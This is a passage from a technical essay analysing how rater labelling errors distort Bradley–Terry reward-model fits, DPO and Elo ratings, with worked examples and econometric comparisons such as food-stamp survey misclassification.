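For small gaps, tanh(d/2) is close to d/2, so g(d) is close to (1 − 2e(0))·d, where e(0) is the flip probability at a gap of zero. The near-tie error from earlier, e = 0.3·exp(−|d|), has e(0) = 0.3, so when the true gap is very small, the fitted gap is only about 40 per cent of it. With a uniform error of 10 per cent, the fitted gap is about 80 per cent of a very small true gap.

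| True gap | Fitted gap, near-tie error | Share kept (%) | Fitted gap, uniform 10% error | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.314 | 63 | 0.397 | 79 |
| 1 | 0.754 | 75 | 0.776 | 78 |
| 2 | 1.734 | 87 | 1.416 | 71 |
| 4 | 3.736 | 93 | 2.047 | 51 |

Proportionally, near-tie error shrinks small gaps most, while uniform error shrinks large gaps most. In the near-tie column, the fitted gaps are smaller than the true gaps by 0.19, 0.25, 0.27 and 0.26. For true gaps of 1 or more, this error curve reduces the fitted gap by about a quarter of a unit, whatever the size of the true gap.

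### What happens at large gaps

When one response is much better, the fit infers the size of the gap from how seldom raters pick the worse one. Bradley–Terry raters with no flips do so with a probability of about exp(−d), and flips add about e. The implied log-odds are therefore roughly

g(d) ≈ −log[exp(−d) + e],

and the larger of the two terms in the bracket decides the result.

If e falls faster than exp(−d), the distortion disappears on easy comparisons. With e = 0.3·exp(−2d), the fitted gap is 0.04 too low at a true gap of 2 and less than 0.01 too low at a true gap of 4. In the working example, e = 0.3·exp(−d) falls at the same rate as exp(−d), so the shortfall levels off at log(1.3), or 0.26. If e falls more slowly, the shortfall grows without limit. With e = 0.3·exp(−d/2), the fitted gaps are 2.80 and 5.14 for true gaps of 4 and 8, and each further unit of true gap adds about half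 a unit to the fitted gap.

If raters make errors at the same rate e on every comparison, the fitted reward gap levels off at log((1 − e)/e) as the true gap grows. This ceiling is 2.20 for an error rate of 10 per cent and 4.60 for 1 per cent.

Even if errors concentrate on near ties, they can therefore still distort the fitted gaps on easy comparisons, depending on how rare they become there. The annotation studies do not measure this. In the Llama 2 data, the flip rate on the strongest safety preferences was at most about 6 per cent, provided the annotators and the reward model did not share mistakes. A constant flip rate of 6 per cent would cap fitted gaps at 2.75 and shrink true gaps of 4 and 8 to 2.50 and 2.75, which are hard to tell apart. Real error rates are probably highest near ties and level off at a small rate elsewhere, because raters are sometimes inattentive or misread instructions.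 In that case the fit understates both very small and very large gaps and is most accurate for gaps in the middle.

### Why no set of rewards fits every pair

A developer who knew the error curve could correct the difference between g and d by inverting the curve one pair at a time, but a reward model's gaps must also add up. If A beats B by 0.5 and B beats C by 2, then A beats C by 2.5. In a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds must add up in the same way. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, identify this as an assumption of the Elo system, which rates chess players with the same formula.

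The recorded labels break the condition. With the near-tie error from the example, the three pairs look like this:

| Pair | True gap | Recorded share for the better response (%) | Implied log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.5 | 57.8 | 0.314 |
| B–C | 2 | 85.0 | 1.734 |
| A–C | 2.5 | 90.3 | 2.234 |

The log-odds for A–B and B–C sum to 2.048, but the direct comparison of A and C gives 2.234. Rater errors lower the log-odds by 0.19 for A–B and 0.27 for B–C, a total of 0.46, but by only 0.27 for A–C. No three rewards can therefore reproduce all three shares, even though every rater in the example works from the same true rewards.

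Bradley–Terry can represent a set of choice probabilities only if each response can be assigned one positive number so that the odds for every pair equal the ratio of its two numbers (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*). The odds for A over C must therefore equal the odds for A over B multiplied by the odds for B over C. Here that product is 1.37 × 5.66 = 7.75, but the recorded odds for A over C are 9.34, so Bradley–Terry cannot represent these probabilities exactly.

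Uniform error also breaks the condition, but in the opposite direction. With 10 per cent of labels flipped, the adjacent log-odds sum to 1.813, while the direct comparison gives 1.653, because the ceiling on log-odds reduces the largest gap most.

The log-odds add up for every combination of gaps only if g is a straight line through zero, g(d) = k·d. One flip curve does produce this line:

e = ½·[1 − tanh(kd/2)/tanh(d/2)].

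The less skilful Bradley–Terry rater from earlier, with b equal to k, can be rewritten as a skilful rater whose choices are sometimes flipped. For k = 0.4, the flip rate starts at 30 per cent, as in the working example, but is still 25 per cent at a gap of 2 and 16 per cent at a gap of 4. This rater makes far more errors than the one in the example, yet the ratios between gaps stay intact. The distortion comes from the shape of the error curve, so a rater who improves quickly as the gap grows can distort the ratios more than one who improves slowly.

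Preference gaps that don't add up are a milder fault than circular preferences. Bertrand and colleagues construct a three-player game in which player 1 narrowly beats both of the others and player 2 easily beats player 3. The players have a clear order, but if the narrow wins have a probability of 55 per cent and the easy win 95 per cent, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks player 2 first. Errors on near-ties cannot produce these probabilities, because the recorded share of wins still rises with the true gap, so player 1 would have to beat player 3 more often than player 2 does.

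The adding up matters most when nobody has compared two responses directly and the model has to infer the result. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show how sensitive this inference is when a probability is close to 0 or 1. In their example, the first option beats a middle option almost always, and the middle option beats the last one only 2 per cent of the time. Moving the near-certain probability from 98.01 to 99.99 per cent moves the inferred preference for the first option over the last from 50 per cent to 99.5. (The paper prints 96, but its formula gives 99.5.)

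Flips distort these near-certain shares. If the true probabilities are 99.99 and 2 per cent, a uniform error rate of 1 per cent lowers the inferred preference from 99.5 to 75 per cent. The near-tie error in the working example leaves it at 99.5 per cent, even though the error rate starts at 30 per cent. That error moves both log-odds towards zero by about the same amount, and because they have opposite signs, the changes nearly cancel. A rare error that occurs at every gap can therefore distort such inferences more than a common error that affects only close pairs.

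### The limiting fit

Training still returns some set of rewards when none fits exactly. The econometrician Halbert White worked out in 1982 what happens to maximum-likelihood estimates, of which a Bradley–Terry fit is one, when the model is wrong. As the data grow, the estimates converge to the parameters whose predicted distribution is closest to the real one. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a pair with recorded share p and fitted share f, it is

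p·log(p/f) + (1 − p)·log[(1 − p)/(1 − f)],

which is zero when f equals p and positive otherwise. The average log loss on a pair equals this divergence plus a term that depends only on p. Minimising the loss over a whole dataset therefore means minimising the average divergence, with each pair weighted by how often raters compared it. The rewards that achieve the minimum are the limiting fit.

Pukdee and colleagues prove this for the Bradley–Terry loss on triplets of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves the same for DPO, where the fitted reward is the closest one that the language model can express.

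When each response has its own free reward, the number of wins that the limiting fit predicts for each response, over all its comparisons, equals the number it actually won. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, call this equality the stability equation, because Elo ratings stop drifting when it holds. They prove that it has exactly one solution, apart from an added constant, as long as a chain of comparisons links every pair of responses.

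Suppose raters compare all three pairs equally often. Solving the equation for A, B and C gives fitted gaps of 0.347 between A and B and 1.798 between B and C. The second gap is 5.2 times the first, while the true ratio is 4. The fit overstates the recorded shares for A–B and B–C by 0.8 percentage points each and understates the share for A–C by the same amount.

The compromise is less even in log-odds, where the fit departs from the implied values by 0.03 for A–B, 0.06 for B–C and 0.09 for A–C. A departure of a given size adds loss roughly in proportion to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half and equals 0.24 for A–B and 0.09 for A–C. The limiting fit therefore stays closest to the labels on the near tie, where flips are most frequent.

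The fitted gaps also depend on how the best fit is defined. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026), a paper on ranking language models without relying on the Bradley–Terry assumption, defines Bradley–Terry scores through a least-squares fit to the log-odds of all pairs. These scores match the usual ones if Bradley–Terry holds, but they differ in the example. Least squares spreads the conflict of 0.186 evenly over the three pairs, which gives gaps of 0.376 and 1.796 and a ratio of 4.8.

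This definition has the advantage that the result no longer depends on how often raters compared each pair, provided every pair has some chance of being compared. But the gap between A and B is still a quarter too small, because the method starts from the recorded shares, which the flips have already distorted.

### How the choice of pairs changes the rewards

The weights in the limiting fit come from the dataset, so two developers with the same responses, the same raters and unlimited labels can end up with different rewards. For A, B and C under the near-tie error, the possibilities are:

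| Pairs that raters compare | Fitted A–B gap | Fitted B–C gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 0.314 | 1.734 | 5.5 |
| A–B and A–C | 0.314 | 1.920 | 6.1 |
| A–C and B–C | 0.500 | 1.734 | 3.5 |
| All three, equally often | 0.347 | 1.798 | 5.2 |
| True rewards | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |

If the data include only two of the three pairs, their recorded shares can't conflict, so the fit matches both exactly, and the third gap is the sum or difference of the two fitted gaps. Other mixtures of the three pairs give an A–B gap between 0.314 and 0.500 and a B–C gap between 1.734 and 1.920.

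In the row without a direct A–B comparison, the fitted A–B gap is correct to three decimals. Raters compare A with C and B with C, and both fitted gaps are too small by 0.27, so the errors cancel in the subtraction. With this error curve, the best way to measure a small gap is therefore to compare both responses with a much worse one rather than with each other. Under a uniform error of 10 per cent, however, the same design gives an A–B gap of 0.238, much less accurate than the 0.397 from a direct comparison. The design also needs many labels, because labels on lopsided pairs carry little information about the exact size of the gap.

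Hamilton and colleagues prove that whenever the log-odds are not additive, at least two ways of choosing the pairs lead to different final ratings. They describe the cause as intransitivity, but their proof requires only that the log-odds sum to different totals along two routes between the same players. Near-tie error meets that condition without making any preference circular.

The size of the steps between responses also matters. Suppose a developer wants to measure a true gap of 4 between two responses and can either compare them directly or use a chain of equally spaced intermediate responses.

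| Comparisons used | Fitted total, near-tie error | Fitted total, uniform 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| One, with a gap of 4 | 3.74 | 2.05 |
| Two, with gaps of 2 | 3.47 | 2.83 |
| Four, with gaps of 1 | 3.02 | 3.10 |
| Eight, with gaps of 0.5 | 2.51 | 3.18 |

Short steps are the worst choice under near-tie error, where the total approaches 1.6 as the steps shrink, and the best under uniform error, where it approaches 3.2. Sun and colleagues recommend fairly close comparisons because they make the estimates more precise, which is sound advice for raters who follow Bradley–Terry. But if raters also flip labels on near ties, the same design maximises the bias, and a developer who doesn't know the error curve may get a very precise but biased estimate.

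Uneven comparison designs can even reverse the order of two responses. For example, responses A, B, C and D might have true rewards of 2.2, 2.0, 1.1 and 0, with raters comparing only A with C, C with D, and B with D. Near-tie error shrinks the fitted gap in each comparison but leaves the recorded majority on the correct side. A's fitted reward relative to D is the sum of two shrunken gaps, while B's is a single shrunken gap, so A gets 1.70 and B gets 1.73. Comparing A and B directly often enough would restore the correct order.

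*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) gives a starker case with five players. The stronger of any two players does at least as well against every opponent, so the true order is clear. Player 2 would beat player 3 in 60 per cent of games, but the two never meet. Player 3 plays only the weakest player and wins 99 per cent of those games. Player 2 would do just as well against the weakest player but is linked to that opponent only through player 4, who beats the weakest player 51 per cent of the time. With unlimited data, the fit ranks player 3 above player 2, with ratings of 4.60 and 0.89.

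Tang and colleagues also simulated 10,000 games on this schedule and computed 90 per cent intervals for the ratings by resampling. The interval was 4.18 to 4.68 for player 3 and 0.72 to 1.17 for player 2. The intervals measure how much the ratings would vary across samples from the same schedule, so they can be narrow and still exclude the right order.

Such reversals don't occur when every player is equally likely to meet every other. Tang and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry fit then ranks the players by their average win rate. When raters err on near-ties, a better response still has a higher recorded win rate against every opponent, so its average is higher and the ranking is correct, although the fitted gaps are wrong. Real pairings are seldom this even. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous language models, Tang and colleagues found a correlation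 of 0.37 between the ratings of the two opponents.

Gopalan and colleagues show that the choice of pairs matters for DPO even when the labels contain no extra errors. In their example, three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a language model with one adjustable number can raise the probability of the first response only by lowering that of the second. If most comparisons are between the first and third responses, training raises the probability of the first and therefore lowers that of the second, the best of the three, so the average reward falls below that of the starting model. If most comparisons were between the first two, training would move in the opposite direction. This happens because of the model's restricted form, not because of rater errors, but the pair counts enter through the same weighted divergence.

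*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also drops the assumption that Bradley–Terry holds and finds that DPO gives more probability to responses that appear more often among the chosen answers than the rejected ones. DPO's result therefore depends on which responses the developer put into the dataset and can differ greatly from what reinforcement learning on the true reward would produce.

### How little of the distortion appears in the loss

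This distortion can be hard to notice during training. In the three-pair example, the limiting fit has an average loss of 0.4742, while the lowest that any predictions could reach is 0.4739. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the conflict at the usual 5 per cent significance level would require about 16,000 labels, split evenly over the pairs.

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, call this difference the minimizability gap. It is the lowest average loss the model can reach minus the average of the lowest losses it could reach on each pair separately. They prove that it is zero if Bradley–Terry holds and the model can represent the true reward. The converse is false. If raters compare only A with B and B with C, the difference is zero because the fit matches both recorded shares, yet the fitted A–B gap is 0.314 instead of 0.5. The loss can show that the recorded shares contradict one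 another, but not that they differ from raters' actual preferences.

Mohri and Zhong also point out that the loss is nearly flat on near-identical responses. A model that gives both the same score can come very close to the lowest possible loss without having learned which is better. On the A–B pair, equal scores give a loss of 0.693, and the best possible prediction gives 0.681. Getting the size of a small gap right therefore lowers the loss very little, even before flips reduce the signal.

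With enough data per item, researchers can detect that the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. Tang and colleagues tested it on eight sets of results, from chess and tennis to Chatbot Arena, by adding variables that could not improve the predictions if the model were true. They rejected it on all eight. For Chatbot Arena, with 1.5 million votes on 129 language models, the standard version of their test did not reject Bradley–Terry, but two other versions did. One added scores that can represent circular preferences, and the other added each language model's Elo rating at the time of the vote.

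Predictions on Chatbot Arena suffered little in practice. Simple Elo ratings had a log loss of 0.6607, slightly better than the 0.6619 from keeping a separate win rate for every pair of models. This is somewhat reassuring for predicting votes, but it is much weaker evidence that the fitted gaps are accurate, since the three-pair example has an even smaller excess loss and still understates the A–B gap by 31 per cent. The rejection also isn't evidence of rater error in particular, because circular preferences and differences of taste would also produce it.

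Pukdee and colleagues observed the convergence in a simulation. They trained a small network on comparisons among 16 items, once with Bradley–Terry choice probabilities and once with probabilities altered so that no rewards could fit them but the limiting fit stayed the same. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the typical distance from that limit fell from 0.25 to 0.07 in the altered version and by about as much in the other. The average error in the altered version's predicted choice probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, because more data could not remove the mismatch with the model. The Bradley–Terry version ended with an average error of 2.8 points.

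In that experiment, the limiting fit was the true reward by design. With near-tie flips, the limiting fit can differ from the true reward, as the values for A, B and C show. A typical reward-model dataset also lacks the repeated comparisons that would reveal conflicts between labels. If each response appears in only one pair, a model that could set each response's reward independently could match every recorded label, so conflicts arise only through the text features that different responses share.

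## When the bias changes only the scale and when it changes feature weights

So far each response has had a reward of its own, which the fit could set freely. A reward model computes rewards from features of the text instead, and its last layer is usually a weighted sum of features that the earlier layers produce. To see what rater errors do to the weights, take the features as given. Let x be the features of the first response minus those of the second, and w the true weights, so that

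d = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model is then a logistic regression of the labels on the feature differences, without an intercept.

If rater errors multiply every weight by the same positive number, the model still ranks all responses correctly and only the scale of its scores is wrong. If they shrink some weights more than others, the model trades one quality against another at the wrong rate. It might, for instance, give a higher score to a response that gains a little detail but loses too much clarity.

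### When a wrong link function does no harm

Flips replace the logistic curve with a different one, so a Bradley–Terry fit to error-prone labels uses the wrong link function. Ruud (1983), in *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, studied when discrete-choice models survive this kind of mistake, and Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, proved a general theorem. Suppose the labels depend on the features only through w·x, by any curve at all. With unlimited data the fitted weights are then k·w, for some number k, if three conditions hold:

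- The loss is convex in the predicted gap.
- The expected loss has a proper minimum.
- For any other weights b, the average of b·x among pairs with the same true gap is a linear function of that gap.

Near-tie error fits the theorem's premise, because the flip probability depends only on |d|. The log loss is convex and has a minimum as long as raters sometimes contradict each other. Whether the theorem applies therefore depends on the linearity condition, which Gaussian and all other elliptically symmetric feature distributions meet.

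Park and Weisberg (1995), in *Fisher Consistency of GEE Models Under Link Misspecification*, give a short proof. Among pairs with the same gap d, the gaps b·x predicted by any candidate weights b may vary, but the chance of each label is the same, so the variation doesn't help predict the labels. Because the loss is convex, replacing every b·x in this group with the group's average cannot raise the expected loss (Jensen's inequality). By the linearity condition, that average is c·d, with the same c at every gap, and the weights c·w predict exactly this value. So for every candidate b, some multiple of w does at least as well.

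Suppose two features have true weights of 0.5 and 2, and their differences are independent and standard normal. The near-tie error from before, e = 0.3·exp(−|d|), multiplies both weights by about 0.86, giving 0.43 and 1.71. A uniform error of 10 per cent multiplies both by about 0.63. The larger weight remains four times the smaller in both cases.

The factor k depends on the data as well as the raters. Under this near-tie error, k approaches 0.4 if all the responses have nearly equal rewards and 0.90 if their rewards are spread very widely.

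### Why features of text seldom qualify

For a reward model, the linearity condition requires the average difference in each feature, among pairs with a given gap, to be proportional to that gap. Because the order of the two responses is arbitrary, the average differences at gaps d and −d have equal size and opposite signs, and the average is zero when the gap is zero. But the relationship between the average difference and the gap need not be linear.

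Many features of text are all or nothing, such as whether a response invents a citation. If an invented citation lowers the reward by 3 units, it will be rare among pairs with a reward gap below 1 and common among pairs with a gap near 3. The average difference in this feature between the two responses therefore jumps as the gap grows, while the theorem requires a steady rise. Other features, such as length, have a few extreme values, or occur together because the same language model tends to produce them.

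Park and Weisberg think the condition will hold at least approximately in many problems, but their simulation shows that the result can depend heavily on the weights. They fitted a straight line to data with a quadratic link. The fitted weights pointed close to the true direction when the features were normally distributed. They were also close with two skewed (exponentially distributed) features when both true weights were 1. The condition holds in that case because each feature accounts on average for half of any given sum of the two. With the same features but true weights of 1 and −1, the condition failed, and the fitted direction was off by an average of 26 degrees over 20 runs. A quadratic link is much further from a straight line than a curve with rater errors is from a logistic one, so the 26-degree figure can't be used to predict the error in reward models.

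In *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*, Duan and Li (1991) derive a limit on the bias in least-squares regression when the condition fails. A limit on the error in direction would help little here, however, because a small weight can have a large relative error even when the angle between the estimated and true weight vectors is small.

### A feature that makes only small differences

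If the true weights are still 0.5 and 2 but each pair differs in only one feature, by one unit, then half the comparisons have a gap of 0.5 and half have a gap of 2. The fit can match both recorded shares exactly, so under the near-tie error the fitted weights equal the fitted gaps from the previous section, 0.314 and 1.734. The first weight shrinks by about 37% and the second by about 13%.

The fitted direction is less than four degrees from the true one, but the error is large enough to change which of two responses scores higher. Suppose response A has five more units of the first feature than response B and one fewer unit of the second. A's true reward is higher by 5 × 0.5 − 2 = 0.5, but its fitted reward is lower by 0.16.

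The outcome changes if both features differ within the same pair. Suppose every pair differs by one unit in each feature, half the time in the same direction and half the time in opposite directions, so the gaps are 2.5 and 1.5.

| How the pairs differ | Weights, near-tie error | Ratio | Weights, uniform 10% error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features, independent and Gaussian | 0.43 and 1.71 | 4.0 | 0.32 and 1.27 | 4.0 |
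| One feature at a time | 0.314 and 1.734 | 5.5 | 0.397 and 1.416 | 3.6 |
| Both features by one unit | 0.498 and 1.736 | 3.5 | 0.266 and 1.387 | 5.2 |
| True weights | 0.5 and 2 | 4 | 0.5 and 2 | 4 |

When both features change in every pair, the small weight is half the difference between the two fitted gaps. Near-tie error reduces one gap by 0.26 and the other by 0.27, so the small weight is almost exactly right. Uniform error reduces the larger gap much more than the smaller one, which nearly halves the small weight.

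When raters err on near-ties, a reward model gives too little weight to a minor feature that they see mainly in pairs that are otherwise equal. Some developers create such pairs on purpose by editing one aspect of a response and leaving the rest alone. This isolates the effect of the edit, but it also means that raters judge every minor feature in close comparisons, where they err most.

Getting a coefficient's sign wrong is worse than getting the ratio between coefficients wrong. Guggisberg (2018), in *Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors*, shows that a misspecified logistic choice model usually converges to the wrong coefficients but gets their signs right under conditions he calls easily satisfied. In one of his simulations, 1,000 people choose between two options, and some people's choices are noisier than others'. The true coefficients were −2 and 1, and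 the best-fitting ordinary logistic model had −1.13 and 0.74. The signs were right, but the ratio of their sizes fell from 2 to about 1.5.

Rater errors on near-ties can even give a feature's weight the wrong sign. Suppose one feature has a true weight of 0.1 and another has a true weight of 1. Half the pairs differ only by two units of the second feature, a true gap of 2, which the fit estimates as 1.734, or 0.867 per unit. The other pairs differ by one unit of each feature in the same direction, a true gap of 1.1, which the fit estimates as 0.849. Because this is less than the 0.867 for the second feature alone, the first feature gets a weight of −0.02, and the model slightly penalizes it instead of rewarding it. Such a reversal requires a very small true weight and an awkward choice of pairs, but a model with thousands of features will have many very small weights.

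### Constant error rates in econometrics

Economists met the same problem in surveys, where the outcome might be whether someone changed jobs or received a benefit. Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998), in *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting*, analysed the case of constant error rates. Let a₀ be the chance that a true 0 enters the data as a 1, and a₁ the chance that a true 1 enters as a 0. If F is the true link function, the probability of a recorded 1 is

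a₀ + (1 − a₀ − a₁)·F(w·x).

The marginal effect of a feature is how much this probability changes when the feature changes slightly. The additive term a₀ doesn't affect that change, so errors multiply every marginal effect by 1 − a₀ − a₁. The method requires a₀ + a₁ to be below 1, since otherwise a recorded 1 would not be evidence of a true 1.

The names "first" and "second" are arbitrary in a comparison dataset, so the two rates are equal unless raters favour a position on the page. When a₀ = a₁ = e, the factor is 1 − 2e, as in the two-stage model.

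Constant errors preserve the relative importance of features in the marginal effects at any one gap, but not in the fitted weights. The 2014 version of *Misclassification In Binary Choice Models* warns that the proportional result need not extend to the estimated coefficients of a probit model, which uses the normal curve as its link. Logistic weights can shift too. In the table above, a constant error of 10 per cent changes a ratio of 4 to 3.6 or 5.2, depending on the pairs. This happens because a logistic fit summarises each feature's effect over all the gaps at which that feature varies, and the fitted curve departs from the recorded one by different amounts at different gaps.

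Near-tie error also distorts marginal effects, shrinking some and enlarging others. The effects are 40 per cent of their true size at a gap of zero but 121 per cent at a gap of 2, because improving the better response further both strengthens the rater's preference and makes a flip less likely. Ratios between features at the same gap stay correct.

Hausman and colleagues simulated the effect of constant errors. According to Hug (2010), in *The Effect of Misclassifications in Probit Models*, they used 5,000 observations of an outcome that depended on three variables, with coefficients of 0.2, 1.5 and −0.6, and reversed 2, 5 or 20 per cent of the outcomes at random. In a later review, *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, Hausman (2001) concludes that an error rate of only 2 per cent can cause significant bias, even in large samples.

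For the design Hug describes, a rough calculation at the average values of the variables suggests that the coefficients shrink by about 5 per cent with 2 per cent errors, 13 per cent with 5 per cent errors and 46 per cent with 20 per cent errors. In a Bradley–Terry fit, constant errors shrink large gaps most, and even a 2 per cent error rate shrinks a gap of 4 by 19 per cent. Error rates that would be negligible elsewhere therefore matter to a developer whose dataset has many easy comparisons.

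Hausman and colleagues also correct the bias by estimating the two error rates along with the coefficients. Hug repeated their simulation with 1,000 to 5,000 observations and found that the corrected model was generally preferable only when the error rate was about 5 per cent or higher. Below that, estimating the error rates can add more uncertainty than the reduction in bias is worth.

Hausman reports that the corrected probit model, applied to real survey data on job changes, estimated an error rate of 6 per cent for people who had stayed in their jobs and 31 per cent for people who had changed. Many of the coefficients changed substantially. A second, rank-based method that assumes no link function gave error rates of 4 and 40 per cent. The model allows different rates for stayers and changers but assumes that each rate is constant within its group, and later work found that assumption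 to be the weak point.

### Errors that depend on the features themselves

Near-tie error depends on the features only through the reward gap, but raters can also make more errors on some kinds of difference than on others with the same gap. Suppose a correct derivation and a clean layout each add 1 to the true reward, and each pair of responses differs in only one of them. If raters flip 20 per cent of the labels on derivations and 5 per cent on layout, the fitted weights are 0.57 for derivations and 0.89 for layout. The weights differ only because derivations are harder to judge. Gaussian features would not prevent this, because the label no longer depends on the reward gap alone.

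Survey researchers regard it as normal for error rates to vary with people's characteristics. *Inference problems in binary regression model with misclassified responses* (2016) lists earlier findings that error rates differ by union membership, income and age. Meyer and Mittag (2017) derive the bias for errors that may be correlated with the explanatory variables and with unobserved influences on the outcome. The bias has a simple form in a linear regression. The recorded label is the true label plus an error, so the fitted coefficients are the true ones plus those from regressing the error on the same variables. A variable unrelated to the true outcome can therefore get a nonzero coefficient because it predicts the errors.

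For non-linear models, Denteh and Nguimkeu (2025), in *Estimating Program Participation with Partial Validation*, give a formula that covers error rates of any form. With a logistic link it reduces to

fitted weights − w = −A⁻¹·E[(a₁s − a₀(1 − s))·x],

where s is the true probability of a 1, E is the average over all comparisons, and A is a matrix that measures how sharply the loss curves between the true weights and the fitted ones. The inner bracket is the net share of choices that the first response loses through flips. Each comparison pushes the weights against its own feature difference in proportion to that loss, and A converts the push into a change in the weights.

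In the two-feature example, flips at a gap of 0.5 lower the better response's win rate by 4.5 percentage points. The curvature there is about 0.24, so the weight falls by 0.045/0.24, or 0.19. At a gap of 2, flips lower the win rate by only 3.1 points, but the weight falls more, by 0.27, because the curvature is only about 0.12.

If flips are equally likely in both directions, the overall bias they cause always opposes the true reward. But Denteh and Nguimkeu point out that the sign of the bias in a single weight cannot be known in advance, because it depends on how error rates and features vary together.

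Errors that favour one side can even create a preference that raters don't have. Suppose length has no value and raters are comparing two equally good responses. In a tenth of the cases where they would have chosen the shorter one, they skim and pick the longer one instead. The longer response then wins 55 per cent of the time, and the fit gives length a weight of 0.20. If the true weight were slightly negative, the fitted weight would have the wrong sign.

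### What the linked food-stamp records show

It is hard to tell whether real errors behave this way without a record of the truth, but economists have such records for some surveys. In *Errors in Survey Reporting and Imputation*, Meyer, Mittag and Goerge linked three household surveys to government files on food stamps, the main US food aid programme, in two states. Depending on the survey and state, between 23 and 50 per cent of households that received food stamps did not report it. A substantial number of households that had received none were recorded in the surveys as recipients.

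Using linked records of this kind, Meyer and Mittag found that their bias formulas were accurate in samples of realistic size and that in most situations misclassification biased coefficients towards zero, understating the effects. But methods that wrongly assume errors to be unrelated to the explanatory variables made the bias worse for every estimator they examined. Methods that let the errors depend on the variables performed well if the researcher had a good model of the errors or some validation data.

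Untreated errors may reverse the sign of an estimated association as well as understate its size. Denteh and Nguimkeu studied enrolment in Ghana's national health insurance, where interviewers asked people who said they were enrolled to show their card. Education, religion and ethnicity had positive associations with enrolment in a standard analysis but negative ones in both corrected models. The corrected estimates may also be wrong, because people without a card to hand may still be enrolled, and the method needs a variable that affects reporting but not enrolment, which Denteh and Nguimkeu admit may be difficult to find. The reversal shows how sensitive such conclusions are to assumptions about errors, but it doesn't show which estimates are right.

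The warning about wrong corrections applies to reward models more directly than the finding about attenuation. Errors that are more common on near-ties do not, by definition, have a constant rate, so a correction that assumes one may do harm. The attenuation was found in one welfare programme, where mistakes were mostly in one direction, and it need not occur with raters who favour long or confident answers. Reward-model developers also have few records like the government files to check ratings against. They can run a program or check a sum, but they cannot look up which of two condolence letters a careful reader would prefer.

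### From fixed features to a neural network

All these results apply directly when a developer freezes a language model and trains only a linear layer on top of it, but not when training also changes the features. In that case, the loss is still convex in the predicted gap but not in the network's parameters, and the network has no fixed list of weights whose direction could be right or wrong.

A version of the proof by Jensen's inequality still works if the network is flexible enough to give every response any reward, and both responses to a prompt are independent draws from the same language model. If the labels depend only on the true gap, replacing each response's fitted reward with the average over all responses of equal true reward cannot raise the expected loss, so the best fit depends only on the true reward. It also rises with the true reward, as in Tang and colleagues' result for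 evenly paired players. Under near-tie error, such a network ranks all the responses to a prompt correctly, unlike the linear model in the two-feature example.

However, the function can differ between prompts. If all the responses to a prompt are within about 0.2 of one another, a gap of 0.2 shrinks to about 0.1. If the responses vary widely, the same gap keeps most of its size, because most of the evidence about it comes from comparisons with much better or much worse responses, where the shrinkage nearly cancels. Reward gaps then can't be compared across prompts, even though the responses to each prompt are ranked correctly.

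The guarantee no longer holds if the developer pairs responses selectively, for example by comparing a strong model's answers with a weak one's. A flexible reward model also doesn't correct errors that depend on length or confidence, because a network that can represent any reward can also represent the raters' mistakes.

Real networks also have far too little data to learn each response's reward separately. A network might learn the value of correctness from pairs in which one response is plainly wrong, and the value of clarity from pairs of correct answers that differ slightly in clarity. Rater errors on close comparisons would then shrink the value of clarity more than the value of correctness. Suppose that, on a new prompt, one response is much clearer and the other is slightly more accurate. The network would have to combine the two values, and it would probably undervalue clarity, just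 as the linear model undervalues a feature that differs only in close comparisons.

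## Effects on accuracy scores and on trained policies

Developers check how often a reward model agrees with held-out labels, and later check the quality of the responses it helped to select or trained a policy to write. They seldom look at fitted gaps or weights directly. Rater errors lower the agreement with held-out labels even for a perfect reward model. Their effect on the responses depends on how the developer uses the rewards.

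### Why a perfect reward model scores below 100 per cent

Suppose a share p of the labels on a pair favour the first response. A reward model that ranks this response higher matches a label with probability p, and one that ranks it lower matches with probability 1 − p. The highest possible accuracy is therefore the average of max(p, 1 − p) over all pairs. If raters mislabel each pair less than half the time, a model reaches this accuracy by ranking every pair correctly.

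The table shows the ceiling for a test set with equal numbers of pairs at four gaps. The near-tie error is again 0.3·exp(−|d|). It flips 8.5 per cent of the labels in this mix, as does the uniform error.

| True gap | No flips (%) | Near-tie error (%) | Uniform error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2 | 57.8 | 60.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 68.0 | 69.2 |
| 2 | 88.1 | 85.0 | 81.6 |
| 4 | 98.2 | 97.7 | 90.0 |
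| All pairs | 80.4 | 77.1 | 75.3 |

A perfect reward model scores 77 per cent here under near-tie error, and would score 80 per cent if raters never flipped a label. Flips lower this ceiling by the average of e(2s − 1), where e is the chance of a flip and s is the chance that a rater truly prefers the better response. On a near tie, 2s − 1 is close to zero, because a flip is almost as likely to correct a wrong choice as to spoil a right one. Near-tie errors therefore lower the ceiling less than the same number of uniform errors.

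Accuracy also reveals little about the distortions described in earlier sections. A model that ranks responses correctly but badly distorts the gaps between them still scores 77.1 per cent. A model that reverses every pair with a gap of 0.5 scores 73.2 per cent, which is 3.9 points lower. Without flips, the loss would have been 6.1 points.

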